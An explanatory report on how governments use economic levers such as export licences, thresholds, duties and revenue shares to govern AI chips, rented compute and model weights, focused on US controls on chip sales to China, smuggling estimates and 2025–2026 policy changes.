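# Economic levers for governing AI chips, cloud computing and model access

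## What is an economic lever, and what does it act on?

An economic lever is a measure that works by changing price, supply, finance or market access. Governments use economic levers to influence who can build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These levers act on what a developer can buy, sell or afford, unlike a law that requires safety tests, which acts on the developer's conduct. The usual targets are the specialised chips that do the calculations, computing power rented in someone else's data centre, and AI models.

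AI uses computing power, or compute, at two stages. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep it private and let users reach a hosted model over the internet.

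Governments already use economic levers on computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were investing in domestic chip production, restricting exports of computing hardware to rival countries and subsidising compute for users outside the big technology companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has revised its rules repeatedly up to 2026.

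### Levers that withhold and levers that pay

Negative levers withhold something or charge for it. The bluntest is refusing an export licence, the government permission needed to send a controlled item, or access to it, to a foreign country or person. After a refusal, that buyer cannot legally get the item at any price. A quota allows a fixed amount, which someone must then allocate. Taxes and tariffs raise the price without capping the amount, so the buyers who value the chips most still get them and the treasury collects money.

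A government can also use negative levers on the buying side, such as excluding a supplier from public purchasing. How much exclusion hurts the supplier depends on how much the state buys and how many firms it can instruct. China is the obvious example of a state with broad influence over purchasing. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report against such sales, predicts that Beijing will use procurement mandates to sustain demand for domestic chips. It also describes Chinese import bans on two downgraded chips from Nvidia, the dominant US designer of AI chips.

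With positive levers, a government pays for something or gives an assurance. A subsidy lowers the cost of a chip factory, a data centre or a researcher's computing time. A guarantee is a promise to bear a loss, or to keep supply open, if something goes wrong. It may cost the government nothing for years and then a great deal. Preferential purchasing gives a favoured supplier sales it can plan around.

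The remaining positive lever is exemption from a licence requirement as a reward for meeting conditions. The reward has value only because the requirement exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, included a small example in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip needs a licence as an AI chip, but a datasheet from an approved designer can remove the presumption. For a transitional period, designers from certain countries could get the same treatment if they agreed to supply information that the factory would pass to the Bureau.

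Withholding something works only if the other side cannot easily get it elsewhere. Any government with money can use payments effectively, but some of the money will go to companies for things they would have done anyway.

### Chips, rented compute and weights

Chips are the easiest of these targets to govern, as Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes argued. Their argument starts with how much compute matters. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing some 350 million times in total. Performance per dollar improved far more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, and measures on price and supply can act on that spending.

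The second step is that governing compute is feasible, because of four properties:

- Detectability. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings with unusual power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
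- Supply chain concentration. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines on which TSMC depends, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. New suppliers cannot enter quickly.

These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, so they support the argument as it stood then. Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs to AI, and with the trained model that comes out:

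| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the reason for the gap between compute and the rest is clear enough. Economists call computing hardware a rival good because while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Published data and algorithms are non-rival, so many people can use the same algorithm at once, and taking it off the original website doesn't remove the copies. Patents, contracts and criminal law restrict copying only partly, and least of all across borders. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA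 encryption algorithm.

Rented compute is close to chips on this scale. Under remote access, the customer sends instructions over a network and never receives the hardware. The owner can end this access by disconnecting the customer, whereas an exporter can't disconnect a chip already delivered abroad. Providers also hold much of the information a regulator would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw among the data providers already collect for billing and other business purposes. It is harder to know who the customer is and what they are doing. A customer turned away by one provider can go to another, or split the work among several in different countries.

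Economic levers are hard to apply to model weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the original owner still has it afterwards, so nothing is missing after a theft. A quota or a per-unit tax makes little sense when one permitted copy can become a thousand. The concentration of trained models is rated "high" because few organisations can build the most advanced ones. This lets governments deal with those organisations before a model is released, but they lose that advantage after an open release.

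A government that controls chips still has some hold over how widely others can run a model whose weights it has lost control of, because running a model takes chips. A single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen, by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues, and serving a large public takes thousands. A government can also target access to a hosted model, which is a service much like rented compute as long as the developer keeps the weights safe. The United States did this in June 2026 with an order on models from the developer Anthropic. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put chips and the weights of certain advanced closed models under a single export-control framework, which it has since rescinded.

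The case for governing hardware has weak points, several of which its proponents listed themselves. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result. Developers may learn to spread training over many data centres, which would make it harder to detect. Ansari adds that chip export controls rely on officials being able, after a sale, to check who uses a chip and for what, notice when it moves on through a third country, and prevent a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Hardware controls also depend on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the technical fixes are developed.

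Chips remain easier to govern than weights despite these objections. But the objections show that control over a first sale is much more limited than control over use.

### How the rules measure a chip

A licensing rule needs a number that separates AI chips from ordinary ones. The US number is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

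added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of the multiply-accumulate step D = A × B + C, the staple calculation of neural networks. The 2 is there because datasheets count this step as two operations. In practice, then, TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

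A data-centre chip falls into the more tightly controlled of two categories if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, which just meets the first threshold.

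For the most powerful version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data, and the Bureau's rule requires the figure without it. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a hardware page for users of its computing cluster, confirms that the value without sparsity is half. So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

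The 16-bit figures give the same answer (989.5 × 16 = 15,832), so the H100 is at about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP says the chip exceeds the thresholds "by almost 10x", which fits the lower threshold of 1,600.

TPP can overstate the performance gap between chips of different generations. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 both perform 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the GB200 reaches 10,000 trillion and the GB300 reaches 15,000 trillion. The GB200 therefore has a TPP of 40,000 and the GB300 has a TPP of 60,000. A developer who trains at 8 bits would get the same speed from either chip, and in December 2025 IFP found no sign that leading developers were using the 4-bit speed for training.

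### How an export licence works

An exporter applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Applications for AI chips must state the combined TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026. The Bureau's *Part 750* describes the rest of the process. Within nine days the Bureau approves the application, notifies the applicant that it intends to refuse, asks for more information, returns the application, or refers it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides on average within 14 days of the departments' deadline. A dissenting department can appeal through two higher bodies and then to the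 President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time when the applicant is answering questions or officials are checking a foreign buyer. If the Bureau intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why and lists any changes that might allow approval, and the applicant has 20 days to respond.

Whether a licence is approved depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while case-by-case review has no such presumption. An approved licence covers named parties and stated uses, normally for four years, and the Bureau can attach further conditions. It can also revoke a licence without notice and order a shipment back while it is at sea. Licences for goods limit quantity and dollar value, but those for software and technology do not, which is sensible because copies can't be counted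 the way physical goods can.

### Aims that pull apart

Governments use these levers for different purposes. One is military advantage. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the US chip controls as serving national security objectives. Another is to keep dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens or computer viruses, away from people who would misuse them. Industrial policy aims to increase factories, jobs and market share at home. Some measures raise revenue. Others are meant to give universities, small companies and poorer countries more access to AI.

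A lever that serves one of these aims can damage another. A tax on chip exports raises money only while the exports continue, which gives the treasury an interest in sales that the defence ministry may want to stop. IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP opposed the sales and the range is wide, but it is hard to dispute that sales would shrink the lead if China cannot make enough chips of its own. Publishing a model's weights creates a similar conflict, because it widens access at once but gives up most of the means of preventing misuse.

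### Five tests for any lever

Five narrower questions are therefore more useful than the vague question of whether a lever "works", and they apply equally to payments and prohibitions.

Refusing a licence stops a future delivery but does not affect chips already abroad or model weights already on someone's hard disk. A subsidy affects only the firms that apply for it.

Controlled goods may reach a forbidden buyer or use, which is known as diversion. The incentive is the price wedge, the gap between what a chip costs where it is freely on sale and what buyers pay where it is restricted. A stricter control tends to widen that gap, which raises the reward for evading it. Subsidies can also be diverted, when recipients spend the money on something else.

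Official estimates of what an economic lever costs can be very small. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2025 rule on chip due diligence to add 375 licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in all. These figures cover only the paperwork. Lost sales, delayed data centres and public money at risk are much larger and much harder to estimate.

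An economic lever often burdens someone other than the party whose behaviour worries the government. A tariff on imported chips raises costs for domestic data centres, and a large cloud company can absorb those costs more easily than a university can. The problem is worse with information goods. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against sharing them would restrict law-abiding people but have little effect on lawbreakers and foreign rivals.

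Some decisions are easier for a government to reverse than others. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip and restore it the next day. A chip is hard to recover once it has been delivered, though newer chips outperform it within a few years. It is awkward to stop subsidising a half-built factory. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to consider reversibility before release.

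## What happens when a licence to buy chips is refused?

The United States has blocked most sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on what refusal does. Chinese companies got fewer chips than they wanted and paid more for them, but they also got many chips that the rules forbade. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though the uncertainty is very large.

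### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, of October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached what would now be a TPP of 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similar variant of the H100. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) judged that the chips China could legally buy in that period were only 10 to 30% less capable than the versions sold elsewhere.

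In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange condition and adopted the two thresholds described earlier, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. A second category covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Because the thresholds are published, chipmakers can design chips to fall below them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell below the TPP limit in the first test and the density limit in the second.

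China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, by Epoch AI's count, before the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped the sales in April 2025. The Bureau used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for named items without changing the general rule. The US government lifted the restriction in July 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips, up to about the level of the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy set a volume cap and was introduced alongside a 25% duty.

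The rules also had to cover chips that reach China through other countries. Before November 2026 exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further and divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country would have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year, would not have counted towards the cap, and data-centre operators with special approval could have exceeded it.

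The Diffusion Rule never operated. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau rescinded it in November 2026. There is therefore no shipment or price data on how country caps affect the chip trade, and claims that the rule succeeded or failed rest on forecasts.

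The rule that rescinded it took effect on 19 November 2026 and extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule also restricts chips for any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

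In the five countries, exporters don't need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. Google or Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). The exemption keeps American cloud companies supplied and reduces the number of applications. But it uses nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness, so an honest local firm faces delays because of what other firms might do.

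### From refusal to smuggling

Refusing licences reduces the legal supply of chips but not the demand for them. Buyers compete for chips already in the country and any that arrive by other routes, which pushes prices above those in countries where exports are unrestricted. Anyone who can buy chips in those countries and deliver them where exports are restricted can profit from the difference. Typically, a buyer in a third country orders the chips and someone then moves them on to China. Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is not illegal, so the legal risk is mostly outside the country.

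The gap between Chinese and US chip prices can change quickly. For Nvidia's B300 server, which holds eight chips, it grew from about $70,000 in late 2025 to about $450,000 by April 2026. In late 2025 the server cost about 4 million yuan (some $570,000) in China and $500,000 in the United States. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on 30 April 2026 that the Chinese price had risen to about 7 million yuan ($1 million). The US price was about $550,000, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

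A smuggler's incentive can be written as a formula:

expected reward = price wedge × number of chips − chance of punishment × penalty.

At April 2026 prices, a hypothetical shipment of 100 of these servers, or 800 chips, would sell for $100 million in China. The wedge of $450,000 per server would come to $45 million. Suppose the penalty is twice the sale price, or $200 million, which is about what Grunewald and Fist thought possible for the largest cases of 2024. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected penalty is $20 million and the smuggler gains $25 million on average. The smuggler would break even at a 22.5% chance of punishment.

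At the late 2025 prices the same shipment has a total wedge of just $7 million. It sells for $57 million, so the penalty is $114 million, and a 10% chance of punishment costs $11.4 million. The smuggler loses money. Enforcement that was strong enough at the old prices is too weak at the new ones, which means that a crackdown has to raise the chance of punishment faster than it raises the wedge. (The example leaves out brokers, transport and the risk of prison. It also ignores that Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, which should reduce what a buyer will pay.)

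The chance of punishment has probably been low. Under US law an exporter is criminally liable only for a wilful violation, and Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau has been reluctant to use the civil penalties that don't require proof of knowledge. Much of the trade also happens outside US jurisdiction, so the Bureau often can't fine the person who profits. In 2024 the Bureau had $55 million for export enforcement and one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling AI chips as the Bureau could spend on stopping them.

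The gap between Chinese and American chip prices can be wide even when a control is working. If smuggling were cheap and safe, competition between smugglers would bring Chinese prices down to nearly the American level. Grunewald and Fist found something close to that in press reports on 2024, when smuggled chips weren't much more expensive than legal ones and arrived within weeks. (Individual deals varied a lot. In Epoch AI's list, one broker sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million, and another sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million.) Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the 2026 increase partly to a crackdown that reduced black-market supply and partly to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. We can't separate the two causes from prices alone, but the prices suggest that diversion had become harder.

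### How many chips reached China anyway

All totals for smuggled chips are modelled estimates because nobody counts the chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They divided smuggling into two routes and broke each into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year. They took ranges for these factors from press investigations and combined them probabilistically. The median would be about 10% of the training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

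Researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated how much stock they had, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling single cards had about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers gave this estimate little weight because some listings were probably fake and the biggest deals would never appear on a public website. In an earlier report, CNAS (2023), they had guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year. They had put even odds on more than 12,500 entering in 2024 if a concerted smuggling effort developed, and their later median estimate is eleven times that number.

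Epoch AI estimated the total diverted computing power in two ways. It first listed alleged diversions from indictments and journalism, discounted them for error, and scaled them up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same 8-bit speed. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

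Epoch AI compared its results with those of Grunewald and Fist and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 together | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

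The agreement between these three estimates adds less support than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method and some of its ranges for the second half of its estimate. All three rely on mostly the same newspaper investigations. I would treat "hundreds of thousands of chips over two years" as well supported and any particular number as a rough guess.

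If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's figures are about 3% of the world's AI computing power, the world had some 22 million. China's legal and home-made chips came to about 1.2 million, or 5 to 6% of the world total, and the smuggled chips raised its share to 8 or 9%. Smuggling on this scale matters a great deal to China but does not bring it close to the United States. The figures for China exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

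### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed allegations

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of it. The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically place only $510 million worth in China, but they also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips, about 1% of those on the list, that are believed to have reached China. Singapore arrested three people in January 2025 over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia.

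The second large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and the claims against it remain allegations. According to the reporting that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Pereira's *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the company has denied wrongdoing.

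On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence for US-controlled goods. Applications for sales to them now face a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not claim any diversion had taken place.

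Experts disagree about how much the listing adds to existing controls. Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwanese factories, so US rules apply to them only through provisions that cover foreign goods made with American technology. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect because Commerce left out the designation that extends a listing to such goods. Tom's Hardware replied that a separate provision already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The reply seems right for the newest chips. For those, the practical change is that Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial as well as a licence requirement.

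The timing of the listing is harder to defend. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce maintains that it followed proper procedure. Either way, about a year passed before the listing, which is long enough for a company under suspicion to buy a lot of chips.

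### What Chinese buyers use instead

A company that cannot buy the chip it wants has other options besides smuggling. It can buy a weaker legal one, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Some buyers turn to old or improvised hardware. The Financial Times found that by 2026 Chinese companies were modifying gaming processors to run AI and paying up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000) for servers with the five-year-old A100, about three times the price in late 2025 (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). A company can also buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which has the longest-lasting consequences because the revenue pays for better chips later.

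Huawei is the main Chinese supplier, but much of its early stock used processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The newer 910C combines two of these dies, and about a quarter of the assemblies fail, so the dies were enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also makes Ascend chips. In mid-2025 the best banned Nvidia chip trained models two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip and had much more mature software. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

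These comparisons are more than a year old, and both sides now have newer chips. More recently, IFP estimated that the US would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. China would then rely almost entirely on its own chips, so the estimate implies that Chinese production equals about 2 to 5% of new American computing power. The price of old A100 servers is consistent with this. Companies would be unlikely to pay triple for five-year-old hardware if good Chinese chips were plentiful, although some may need Nvidia's software.

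### A lead in computing power or a protected market for Huawei?

Supporters of refusal mainly argue that selling the chips would narrow the gap in computing power between the US and China. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would give China 15 to 83 units of new computing power for every 100 added in the US, instead of 2 to 5.

But the figure of 2 to 5 assumes no smuggling, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in around 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. IFP's comparison also counts only new chips, leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and measures hardware when the real concern is what people do with it. DeepSeek's models strongly illustrated this last point, and many commentators took them as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist answered that DeepSeek had bought its H800s legally before October 2023, so its models were evidence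 only about a control that barely restricted performance. They added that the company's founder had himself named the chip bans, not money, as its problem. I find this answer convincing for early 2025, but it weakens each year as Chinese developers train new models under the tighter rules.

Nvidia and other critics argue that refusing licences gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The sales Nvidia lost would have funded its research, and some of that money now funds research at Huawei.

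The market-share figures show that Nvidia lost customers, but not that American refusals were the only cause, since Beijing also protects the Chinese market. After Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted its import. Licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and none had shipped. Chinese customs was holding up approved chips, and Nvidia later stopped selling the H200 to China. Critics can fairly reply that years of American restrictions persuaded Beijing to stop relying on Nvidia. If so, the protection has become permanent, and granting licences now won't restore the old market.

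The disagreement depends largely on what limits Chinese production. If Chinese factories are short of customers and money, each refused sale helps them grow. If they are short of the machines that make advanced chips, extra demand mostly raises prices and profits, and output grows slowly. IFP's low figure for Chinese production in 2026, at a time of very high prices, suggests a shortage of machines. But it is weak evidence about 2030, because by then several years of guaranteed sales could have paid for China to build its own machines.

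### The 2026 defence bill

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). As introduced, the bill required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences and allowed Congress to block them by joint resolution. The defence bill that the House passed later in the year had no comparable provisions.

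The Megaspeed affair changed the politics of chip restrictions. In November Huang resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. Members of both parties then pressed for chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that by 4 December the congressional leaders and committee chairs involved had agreed to include three measures. Neither chamber had yet passed the final text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

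The revised AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation newer than the H200. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one for the most advanced chips. The bill also has provisions against remote access. The main change for exporters is that an administration could no longer allow sales of these chips as a concession in negotiations with Beijing.

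The Chip Security Act targets diversion. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so smugglers would have to weigh a higher chance of punishment. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of the agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can report the location of Nvidia processors.

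The third measure, the Match Act, deals with substitutes by further restricting the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. US officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version banned companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. ASML, a Dutch company, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so it would bear much of the measure's cost.

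## Can a government charge for access instead of forbidding it?

A government can also allow a sale and take part of the price. The United States has tried this with AI chips for China since August 2025, asking first for 15% of the revenue and later for 25%. The Commerce Department then licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, Beijing kept most of them out, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping. The charge probably raised between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars, but it had little visible effect on how many chips China got.

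### From 15% to 25%

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20-class chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Late that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had yet to publish a regulation setting out the terms (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if political obstacles cleared, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its next earnings call, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

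On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 (15,832 against 2,368), so the higher rate applied to a much more powerful chip.

Neither rate was high enough to make Nvidia give up the sales. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026, so $100 of sales cost it about $25 to produce. After a 25% charge, it would still keep about $50. It could also pass the charge on by raising its prices in China. The charge would deter sales more if Nvidia were short of chips, because it could then sell the same chips elsewhere without paying the charge. At these rates, a charge mostly collects money from sales the government has already decided to allow, and any real restraint has to come from the licence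 conditions.

### How a charge on exports became an import duty

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. It rejected a tax on insurance for exported goods in *United States v. IBM* (1996), and a harbour charge on exporters in *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998) because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than their use of the harbour. A payment of 15% or 25% of revenue also depends on value, so the government would struggle to defend it as the price of a service.

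Calling the payment a licence fee wouldn't help, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system, prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Press reports, including Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025), still called the December payment a "fee".

In January 2026 the administration got around both bans by combining two measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 13 January offered case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. A direct shipment to China from any other country still faced a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. The chips also had to pass tests at an independent US laboratory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring it to the United States before shipping it to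 China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on imports of such chips, except those that help build up the American technology supply chain.

A chip for China therefore goes through four steps. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, Nvidia imports it and pays the duty, the laboratory does its tests, and Nvidia exports the chip under licence. The laboratory may test only a representative sample, but every chip has to leave from the United States to qualify. The government collects the duty at the second step, before any export. The licence and the payment are formally separate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release on the rule, lists requirements on supply, customer screening and testing but no payment.

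The arrangement is clever, but it might not survive a legal challenge. US customs law normally refunds nearly all the duty on goods that an importer re-exports unused, so the charge raises money only if the government withholds the refund. A challenger could argue that a non-refundable duty on goods that enter the country only to leave it is in effect an export tax. Nvidia is the obvious challenger, but it lobbied for the sales and would risk losing them.

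A 25% import duty may also raise less than a 25% share of revenue, because customs officials charge it on the value of the goods at import, which may be lower than the final price in China. If Nvidia declares $20,000 for a chip that it sells for $30,000, the duty is $5,000, or about 17% of revenue. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) describes a 25% cut of revenue as a condition of the Bureau's rule, but Covington's detailed list of the conditions does not include it.

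### The conditions of the January rule

To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's newer GB200, with a TPP of 40,000, does not. The applicant then has to satisfy nine conditions:

- The chip is on ordinary sale in the United States, and the applicant reports how many units US customers have received.
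- There are enough chips for US customers, and the exports won't take factory capacity away from them.
- The total TPP exported under the licence is at most 50% of the total TPP of the identical chip shipped for use in the United States since it went on sale there.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no blacklisted or military user gets them or rents time on them.
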